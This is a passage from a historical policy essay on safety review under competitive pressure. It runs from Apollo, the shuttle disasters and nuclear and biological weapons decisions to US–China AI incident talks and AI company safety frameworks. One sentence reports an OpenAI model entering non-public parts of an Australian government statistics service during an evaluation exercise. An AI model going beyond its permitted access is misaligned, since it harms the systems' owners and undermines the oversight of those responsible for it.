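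A rough calculation shows why this was open to question. Mueller told Congress in 1966 that the chance of bringing back something deadly was one in a hundred million, and later that year he said one in a billion. If the lower figure was right and such an organism would have killed all 3.6 billion people then alive, the expected loss was 3.6 deaths. If lifting the sealed spacecraft aboard had removed a tenth of that risk, it would have prevented 0.36 expected deaths, making it worthwhile unless it raised the chance of losing the three-man crew by more than 12 percentage points.

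These assumptions favor the quarantine, since Mueller's odds were guesses and few organisms could kill everyone. The laboratory's own failures also gave NASA a good counterargument. If microbes would have escaped in Houston anyway, risking the crew at sea might have achieved almost nothing. But this is a reason to fix both the recovery at sea and the laboratory, which would probably have taken more time than the schedule allowed.

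The difference may have causes other than self-interest. The fire had already happened, and engineers could find faulty wiring and test a new hatch. Nobody had seen a lunar microbe, and most of the scientists involved did not believe any existed. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". An agency with no rival might have neglected the quarantine too, but without a deadline, Sencer and Vishniac could have asked for more time.

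### Challenger and Columbia

Two later accidents show that schedule pressure can weaken safety review even without a race to the Moon, and even when a crew's lives are at stake. By 1986 NASA had promised frequent space shuttle flights and was struggling to deliver them. On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning because they feared the boosters' rubber seals would fail in the cold. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

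Like the Apollo missions, the shuttle had a flight readiness review. But the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that engineers had originally recommended against it. The commission also criticized the pressure that NASA's flight schedule had put on the program.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* shortly after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. Foam had struck shuttles many times without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The shuttle broke up during its return on February 1, killing seven more astronauts. Investigators found that managers had been under pressure to finish a major stage of the International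 Space Station by February 2004, though the United States was by then building the station with Russia, its former rival.

These deadlines came from budgets, promises and managers' own targets. An organization can therefore create much of the pressure that people blame on a race, so it is harder to tell how much of Apollo's haste came from competition with the Soviet Union and how much from Kennedy's deadline.

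NASA's outside safety panel existed throughout both programs. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reports that all nine members resigned in 2003 after criticism from Congress and the *Columbia* investigators. Congress kept the panel but broadened its role. It must now report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator, and it examines management and safety culture along with hardware.

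## Deciding whether to build a weapon at all

The engineers who campaigned for safer bombs still wanted the United States to have them, and NASA's reviewers wanted to reach the Moon. A review of ends, by contrast, is about whether to go ahead at all. In weapons programs, a few scientists or officials have usually done this review, advising the government in secret. Between 1942 and 1969, American advisers considered whether an atomic bomb might destroy the world, whether to drop it on a city, whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and whether to keep biological weapons. Only the review of biological weapons led the government to give up a weapon.

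### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others. Teller hoped that an atomic explosion could start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose nuclei would join and release energy. He then asked whether it might also start fusion in the air. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

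Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Konopinski later did much more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

The fullest surviving analysis is a 1946 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot electrons would radiate energy away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy would escape. When unsure of a number, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than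 measurements of similar reactions suggested, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electron volts, about the most it could.

Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest near 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region had to be about 57 meters in radius, or the fast particles from each reaction would escape before heating anything. By a rough calculation, heating that much air would take all the energy from fissioning about a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The first atomic bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and the report estimated that at most about 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way.

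The report nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental evidence.

Compton gave a less reassuring account in 1959 to the writer Pearl Buck, who reported that he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of catastrophe were slightly less than three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, and the 1946 report gives no probability. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up. But Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that he regarded such a risk as roughly the most he could accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

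This review was possible during the race because it took a few physicists only a short time, three years before there was a bomb to test. The danger also threatened the people building the bomb as much as anyone else. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This fits the predictions that review survives when an accident would hurt the racer and when the delay is small. But since the answer was favorable, we don't know whether the government would have stopped if Bethe had found a real danger. If only the United States had stopped, the danger would have remained, because a German bomb could also have ignited the air.

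In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) praises the physicists for taking the question seriously but criticizes how they answered it. Nobody outside the project checked their work, and they had a reason to want a reassuring result. He suggests that a second team should have repeated the analysis independently and a third should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead. Both teams could have worked in secret.

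Ord also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos predicted an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got three times that, because its scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, since those scientists were trying to predict the actual yield, whereas the 1946 report used worst-case assumptions and still found a huge margin of safety. But pessimistic assumptions protect only against dangers that someone has thought of, and the Castle Bravo scientists had dismissed a reaction that mattered.

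### The Franck Report

Manhattan Project scientists could ask whether the bomb would destroy the world, but their superiors did not want them to discuss its purpose. Ord writes that in 1941 President Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and that his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the scientists not to discuss such policy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but that Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright.

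Germany, the Manhattan Project's original rival, surrendered in May 1945, when the project was weeks away from a working bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. The online history *The Manhattan Project* reports that over lunch on May 31, its members discussed demonstrating the bomb to Japan without killing anyone. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the area, and the weapon would lose its power to shock. The next day the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

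Compton told the Chicago scientists about the committee's work on June 2. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a reply, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), on June 11. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium. A larger stockpile would not protect American cities, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They saw an international agreement as the remaining protection. A surprise attack on Japan would make an agreement harder to reach, because other countries would not trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it.

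Franck and colleagues proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could seek international approval to use the bomb against Japan.

The Franck Report also made an argument for readers who thought an international agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, it would begin in earnest the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, so the United States should delay that demonstration. In another five or six years, the country could have a large stockpile while its rivals were still unsure whether a bomb was possible. This argument also counted against the desert demonstration that the report proposed, and the report did not resolve the conflict.

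Franck took the report to Washington, but one of Stimson's aides turned him away. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) doubts that Stimson ever saw it. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. Army censors later inked out parts of the report. They changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand" and removed a sentence that followed an explanation that fear of Germany had been the reason for building the bomb (Wellerstein, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, 2012).

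The Interim Committee asked its scientific panel for advice on the bomb's first use. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated June 16, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed, but wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used, and disclaimed any special competence in political or military questions. *The Manhattan Project* dates the committee's final decision, which kept to its original plan, to June 21.

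The dissenters were well informed about the coming arms race. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. They knew much less about the war. They doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though the Soviet Union had also attacked it by then. The scientific panel knew little more about the war than the dissenters did. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

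The real opportunity for review had passed before either group started writing. Franck's group had nine days to try to reopen a decision that the committee had already made. The pressure to move quickly came from the war with Japan and from the money already spent. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. A race doesn't explain the rush very well, since Germany was beaten and, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee believed that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. Ord reports that it never reached him and that it led General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to fire many of the signers.

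### The 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which revived interest in Teller's fusion bomb, known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States was doing enough. The committee met on October 29 and 30 without one of its nine members, Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe. It heard from a senior State Department official, the commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

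The eight members present at the meeting of the General Advisory Committee (1949) all opposed an all-out program to build the Super, or hydrogen bomb. Unlike an atomic bomb, which could destroy a military target, the Super had no upper limit on its power and would be useful mainly against whole cities. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they favored making more atomic bombs. They also gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made a concerted effort. None of the eight had signed the Franck Report, although Seaborg, who was absent, had.

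They disagreed about what the United States should promise, and set out their positions in two annexes:

- **The majority**, Oppenheimer and five others, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes their hope of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". They expected that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.
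- **The minority**, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The minority's proposal was the more practical of the two because it made American restraint depend on what the Soviet Union did. It also offered an easy way to find out whether Soviet leaders were interested.

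Supporters of the Super thought such restraint would give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote to Truman in November that it was unwise to renounce any weapon an enemy could be expected to have, and that moral arguments were unlikely to sway a "government of atheists". Ernest Lawrence, who had served on the 1945 scientific panel, feared the Soviet Union had already started, and lobbied in Washington for reactors to make the materials a Super would need. Teller agreed that the country must not come second. He also argued that scientists should find out what was possible and leave elected leaders to decide whether to build or use it. The Joint Chiefs said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon.

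Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisory committee. In its report to Truman, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission said that it normally decided on new weapons itself but could not resolve this question. The advisers reconsidered in December, and none wanted to change position.

Truman then asked the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman to advise him. They met him on January 31, 1950, for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, quotes Truman's announcement that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

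### Would delay have been safe?

Strauss and Lawrence were right that the Soviet Union had started work on a fusion bomb. *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a history by a physicist who took part in the work, says that four Soviet scientists proposed one in December 1945. Its author suspects that the idea came from spies. In the design, called the "Tube", an atomic bomb at one end of a long tube of deuterium would start a fusion reaction that traveled along it. The Soviet Union put off further calculations until it had an atomic bomb to light the tube. The calculations eventually indicated that the reaction would produce about as much energy as it lost, with large errors either way. Another Soviet group, which included Andrei Sakharov, had begun work on a different and more practical design in 1948.

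The American Super was essentially the same design as the Tube and would not have worked either, so Truman had committed the country to a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, and the United States tested it on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's design in August 1953, but most of its power came from fission. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

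These dates allow a rough estimate of how far delay would have set the United States back. The United States needed 33 months from Truman's decision to its first test. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have had a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. By then the United States had thousands of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a few hundred, so a six-month Soviet lead in one type of weapon would probably not have been decisive. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, likewise concluded that the advisers had been basically correct. York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he was not predisposed to oppose the bomb.

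This calculation benefits from hindsight. In 1949 American officials had just failed to predict the date of the first Soviet atomic test, and they could not have known how long Sakharov's group would take. They might also have failed to recognize the 1953 test as a warning. But the Soviet program might have moved more slowly without an American program to catch up with, and smaller-scale American research could have continued during the delay.

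The case for renouncing the weapon permanently is weaker than the case for waiting. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. According to Milestone Documents, Oppenheimer changed his mind after the breakthrough of 1951, largely because he now thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build the bomb. But the United States never tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal, so Sakharov's opinion is the best available evidence of how Stalin would have responded.

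The review did not change the decision, and the reviewers' chairman, Oppenheimer, later lost his security clearance. The government revoked it after a 1954 security hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Anyone who advised on a later weapon would have known that opposing it could put their own clearance at risk.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had an arsenal of germs that could kill people, make them ill or destroy crops. The Army's doctrine was to hold the lethal ones as a deterrent and to use them in retaliation if a president approved. Nobody had reviewed the policy as a whole for years. Members of Congress were asking questions, partly because the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

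Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, whose department owned the weapons, asked for a review in April 1969, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The National Security Archive adds that he expected criticism of the programs. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the studies on May 28. At a meeting on October 30, he consulted officials from the State and Defense departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House science office, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Outside scientists contributed through the president's science advisers. The council's staff submitted the study on November 10.

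On November 25 Nixon renounced all biological warfare and limited American research to defense. He ordered the existing stocks destroyed and later extended the policy to toxins, poisons that living things produce. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger also required officials to review the remaining research every year, which gave them a way to check that it was still defensive.

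Nixon's public explanation was that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His advisers also had more practical reasons. Germs take days to make people ill and their spread depends on the weather, so a commander could not count on them in battle. The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. And because germ weapons are cheap, a country that perfected them would show poorer states how to get a weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capability, but they were not prepared to fight for it as they had for the hydrogen bomb.

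The Soviet Union did not follow the American example. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or possessing these weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then secretly expanded its program, and around 1973 created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet program, which prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons and tried to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth in 1992.

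Some scientists from the Soviet program later said that their superiors never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were cheating too. Unilateral restraint therefore failed to stop the Soviets, as Strauss had predicted it would in the case of the hydrogen bomb. The failure did little military harm to the United States, which still had its nuclear deterrent, but it put people everywhere at risk from a larger and more dangerous germ program than the one Nixon had closed.

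### Did the weapon have to look dispensable?

The four questions separate the review of 1969 from the others:

| Review | Live rival? | Time and information? | Power to stop the work? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | Germany, as people believed | Plenty of time, but no outside check | Probably, through Compton | Nothing, because the danger was not real |
| Franck Report, 1945 | No immediate one | Days, with little knowledge of the war | No | Nothing |
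| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Soviet Union | Three months, with poor intelligence | No, only to advise | Nothing |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union | Seven months, with every major agency involved | Yes, because the president had asked for options | The United States gave up its arsenal |

On one reading of this record, deliberation leads a state to give up a weapon only when the weapon looks dispensable. Nixon gave up a weapon his generals valued only moderately, and he kept a far more powerful deterrent. Ord describes a smaller wartime case that also fits. By 1943, American physicists were studying radioactive poisons because they feared that Germany might use them against Allied food supplies. They dropped the work when further analysis suggested that such an attack was unlikely.

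The best argument against this reading is that biological weapons were not obviously dispensable before the review. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could cause casualties over very large areas. The Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, looked at the same technology and decided to spend heavily on it. Nixon also worried that poorer countries would copy the weapon, which would have made little sense if it didn't work. On this view, the review changed what officials thought the weapon was worth, because they had to weigh the Army's case against those of diplomats, scientists and intelligence analysts.

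The hydrogen bomb also shows that a government may build a weapon even when its advisers think the country can do without it. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee argued that the United States could already retaliate by other means, which was nearly the same argument that prevailed twenty years later. The committee lost because Truman and the Joint Chiefs, who would have to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one, disagreed.

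A review can persuade a government that it doesn't need a weapon, but no government in these cases gave one up while its leaders still thought they needed it to keep pace with a rival. Compton's remark about the Nazis is the only sign that one might have done so, and it concerned a bomb that would have killed everyone, including its makers.

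## Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals that refuse to give up a weapon can still help each other keep it under control. Unlike the test pause of 1958 to 1961, this cooperation lets both sides keep competing. It is difficult, however, to show a rival how to make its weapon safer without also showing it how to make the weapon more effective. The United States has faced this problem several times with the locks on its nuclear weapons.

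### Coded locks

The switches and barriers that Sandia designed protect a weapon against accidents. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the weapon that stops anyone without the right codes, such as a thief or an officer acting without orders, from arming it. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) explains that two different codes must be entered at about the same time, so that no one can arm a weapon alone.

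The first electromechanical version of the lock had four digits, or 10,000 combinations. Someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later versions used six or twelve digits and shut down after a limited number of wrong attempts. If a twelve-digit lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of opening it. A thief might also try to wire around the lock, so designers place it deep among parts the weapon can't work without.

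The United States adopted the locks because it kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies to use in a war. In December 1960 members of Congress toured the bases and were alarmed to find that little more than a lone American sentry stood between some of these weapons and the allied crews. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the motive as making competitors safer to keep America safe.

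The two-month review example shows another reason to want a careful rival. When a careless rival was due to finish within four months, skipping review was worth 40 to the racer and reviewing was worth 31. A safety device that halved the rival's accident risk to 10% without speeding it up would raise the value of reviewing to 43, making it the better choice. But if the device also shortened the rival's four-month window by more than about 12 days, to less than 3.6 months, skipping would again be better. Even a small leak of knowledge that speeds up the rival can therefore cancel the benefit of safety aid.

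### Why willingness is not enough

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others. He argues that wanting to help is enough for sharing to succeed only when the technology is simple. For example, an engineer who hears that a weapon can have a combination lock can work out how to build the lock.

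Complex safety technology is harder to share because much of the knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn by experience which parts fail and how to test them, so they have to work alongside the people they are helping. An advanced lock is also so closely tied to the rest of the weapon that explaining it can expose the weapon's design. Suppliers fear giving away secrets and recipients revealing their own weak points. Ding's solution is regular contact between the two sides' engineers, who come to trust each other and learn what they can discuss safely.

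He tests this argument on four cases:

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early, simple locks | Very little | The United States shared the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Advanced locks | Recent and fragile | It did not share them |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced locks | Little | It did not share them, but gave simpler help |
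| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced safety and security methods | Regular | It shared them |

American officials could share the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union mostly by talking about it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons, but it is hard to show that American statements were the reason.

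Chinese weapons scientists were interested in American locks in the 1990s, when the two countries' weapons laboratories were starting to work together. The contacts broke down in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientists in the two countries had already begun to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, and soon extended this to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. If Ding is right, friendly contact on civilian subjects was not enough to support an exchange about weapons.

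Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that militants might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites but did not share the locks that prevent unauthorized use of American warheads.

Ding cites American cooperation with Russia as a success. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, and in December 1994 their governments agreed to let them exchange information on warhead safety and security. Engineers who had spent their careers designing weapons for use against the other's country met regularly for years.

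### Other explanations

All four cases fit Ding's theory, but four cases can't rule out many alternatives. A yes-or-no feature assigned to each case by coin toss would match all four outcomes one time in 16. With ten such features, the chance that at least one would match all four outcomes is 48%. Ding's theory also combines two features, complexity and contact, which makes it easier to fit to the cases. The cases are better evidence if officials at the time gave the reasons that the theory predicts, since coincidence would not explain that.

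Russia is the only successful case with complex technology, so anything else that set it apart from China and Pakistan could explain the result. One difference is that the Cold War was over. In the early 1990s American officials feared a weak Russia that might lose control of its weapons more than a strong one, so they had an unusually strong reason to help.

The other two cases, Pakistan and China, had their own obstacles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is one of those countries, and lawyers could argue that a lock counted as help. Pakistani officials also had reason to fear that an American lock would contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. China is one of the five, so the treaty can't explain the refusal to help it, but the spying accusations might.

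Contact between engineers may be as much a result of good relations between governments as a cause of cooperation. Recent events in China suggest that it is partly both. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe joint work between 2014 and 2020 that built on long relationships between scientists and addressed dangers such as nuclear terrorism. But NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Personal ties did not restore the official program, but they kept unofficial talks going. Experts met in July 2026 at a center outside Beijing that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier.

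The Russian case is also weaker on the first of the four questions, whether there was a live rival, because Russia in 1994 was hardly racing the United States. The Soviet Union certainly was in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. So the United States shared safety technology during an intense race in only one of Ding's cases, and in that case it had to share little more than an idea.

### Could safer weapons make a rival bolder?

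Safety aid may backfire if it encourages the recipient to take more risks, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may move them closer to a border or give them to more units. American history offers some support for this. The United States put nuclear weapons in Europe before it had locks, but the locks probably made it easier to keep the weapons there.

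The usual reply is that the recipient would have to become much bolder to cancel the benefit. For example, if a country has ten weapons in the field, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of unauthorized use in a year, the total risk is about 1%. If locks cut the chance per weapon tenfold, the country would have to field more than 100 weapons before the total risk was higher than it was without locks.

This reply fails if the locks lead the country to drop other precautions it was relying on. For example, a country might keep its weapons in pieces, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone could assemble and use one. If it began keeping them assembled because it had locks, and the chance rose to 1 in 10,000, the risk per weapon would be ten times higher. Observers have long believed that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so the objection is more serious there than it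 was for the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

However, a country that keeps its weapons in pieces would probably assemble them in a crisis, with or without locks, which is when it would need locks most. A supplier can also choose help that doesn't make weapons quicker to use, such as better vaults and guards. The objection is a good reason to check how a rival already controls its weapons before offering anything, but it doesn't justify refusing all help.

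### What countries could share about AI

AI developers face the same choice between sharing an idea and sharing the details. RAND warns that helping China with AI safety could also help it make its AI more capable. RAND suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects and discuss how to manage risks and report incidents.

The line between ideas and details runs through most safety methods:

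| Safety method | What a country could share as a general idea | What would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | What happened and which systems are in danger | Records of how the model did it, which show what else it can do |
| Tests before release | Which dangers to test for and who decides | The test questions, the model's scores and the techniques for bringing out its full ability |
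| Protection of model files | A rule that two people must approve access | The layout of the security system |
| Misuse filters | Using a second model to check requests and answers | The filter itself, which an attacker could study |
| Training a model to behave as intended | Published methods and principles | The training data and procedures |

The two-person rule for model files is the closest equivalent to a permissive action link, and a company could adopt it without learning anything about a rival's model. Sharing training methods would reveal much more. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots both better behaved and more useful, so a company that explained exactly how it did this would give away part of its product.

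Sharing general safety ideas, which is the easy kind of sharing, is also less valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Researchers publish a great deal about AI safety, so Chinese and American developers already know most of these ideas. Official cooperation could add sensitive details, which are hard to share, or assurance that the other side is using the known methods. McNaughton's speech gave no such assurance about Soviet weapons.

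### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun with the easier subjects. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In the same interview, he called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Four months later the two sides had still signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

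On September 20 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump was meanwhile resisting calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. American officials were thus willing to discuss safety with a rival while refusing to let it catch up, as decoupling requires.

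Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

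Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

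These gaps matter because a government can easily mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had ordered the intrusion. A quick message could have reassured them, but only if they believed it, and it would have revealed something about what the model could do.

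Researchers have proposed ways to make the channel work. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that no country had working criteria for deciding when to take an incident to other governments, and drafted a common set. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum that draws on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that officials should use the channel routinely between emergencies. Ding also emphasizes regular contact. However, the people most worth connecting may be engineers at private AI companies, and neither treasury officials nor diplomats can replace them.

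Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The year's talks have produced a dialogue, a promised channel and an undefined commitment, but no announced transfer of safety technology. None of these limits how fast either country develops AI, as separate proposals for an internationally paced race aim to do.

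Ding's theory would predict this result, because the two countries have political backing for talks but few trusted contacts between the people who build the systems. Mutual suspicion explains the result just as well. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the September talks took place amid accusations of AI theft. Similar accusations, about stolen warhead designs, ended the laboratory exchanges in 1999.

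## Review and delay inside AI companies

In late 2026, while the US and Chinese governments were in talks, OpenAI held back a finished model and Anthropic delayed training its next one. Both companies have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards required at stated levels of model capability. These frameworks resemble the graded laboratory rules for recombinant DNA, except that each company writes its own rules and can change them.

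### How a safety framework works

A company describes a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that ability would require. Its staff test new models for the ability, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. If a model has it, or the tests can't rule it out, senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to continue.

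The details vary between Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

| | Anthropic (July 2026, for AI that speeds up AI research) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the line | AI doubles the pace of progress, or a model could replace all the research staff | "High": the model could make known routes to severe harm easier. "Critical": it could open new ones | The model reaches a "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks. Early-warning tests sound the alarm before that |
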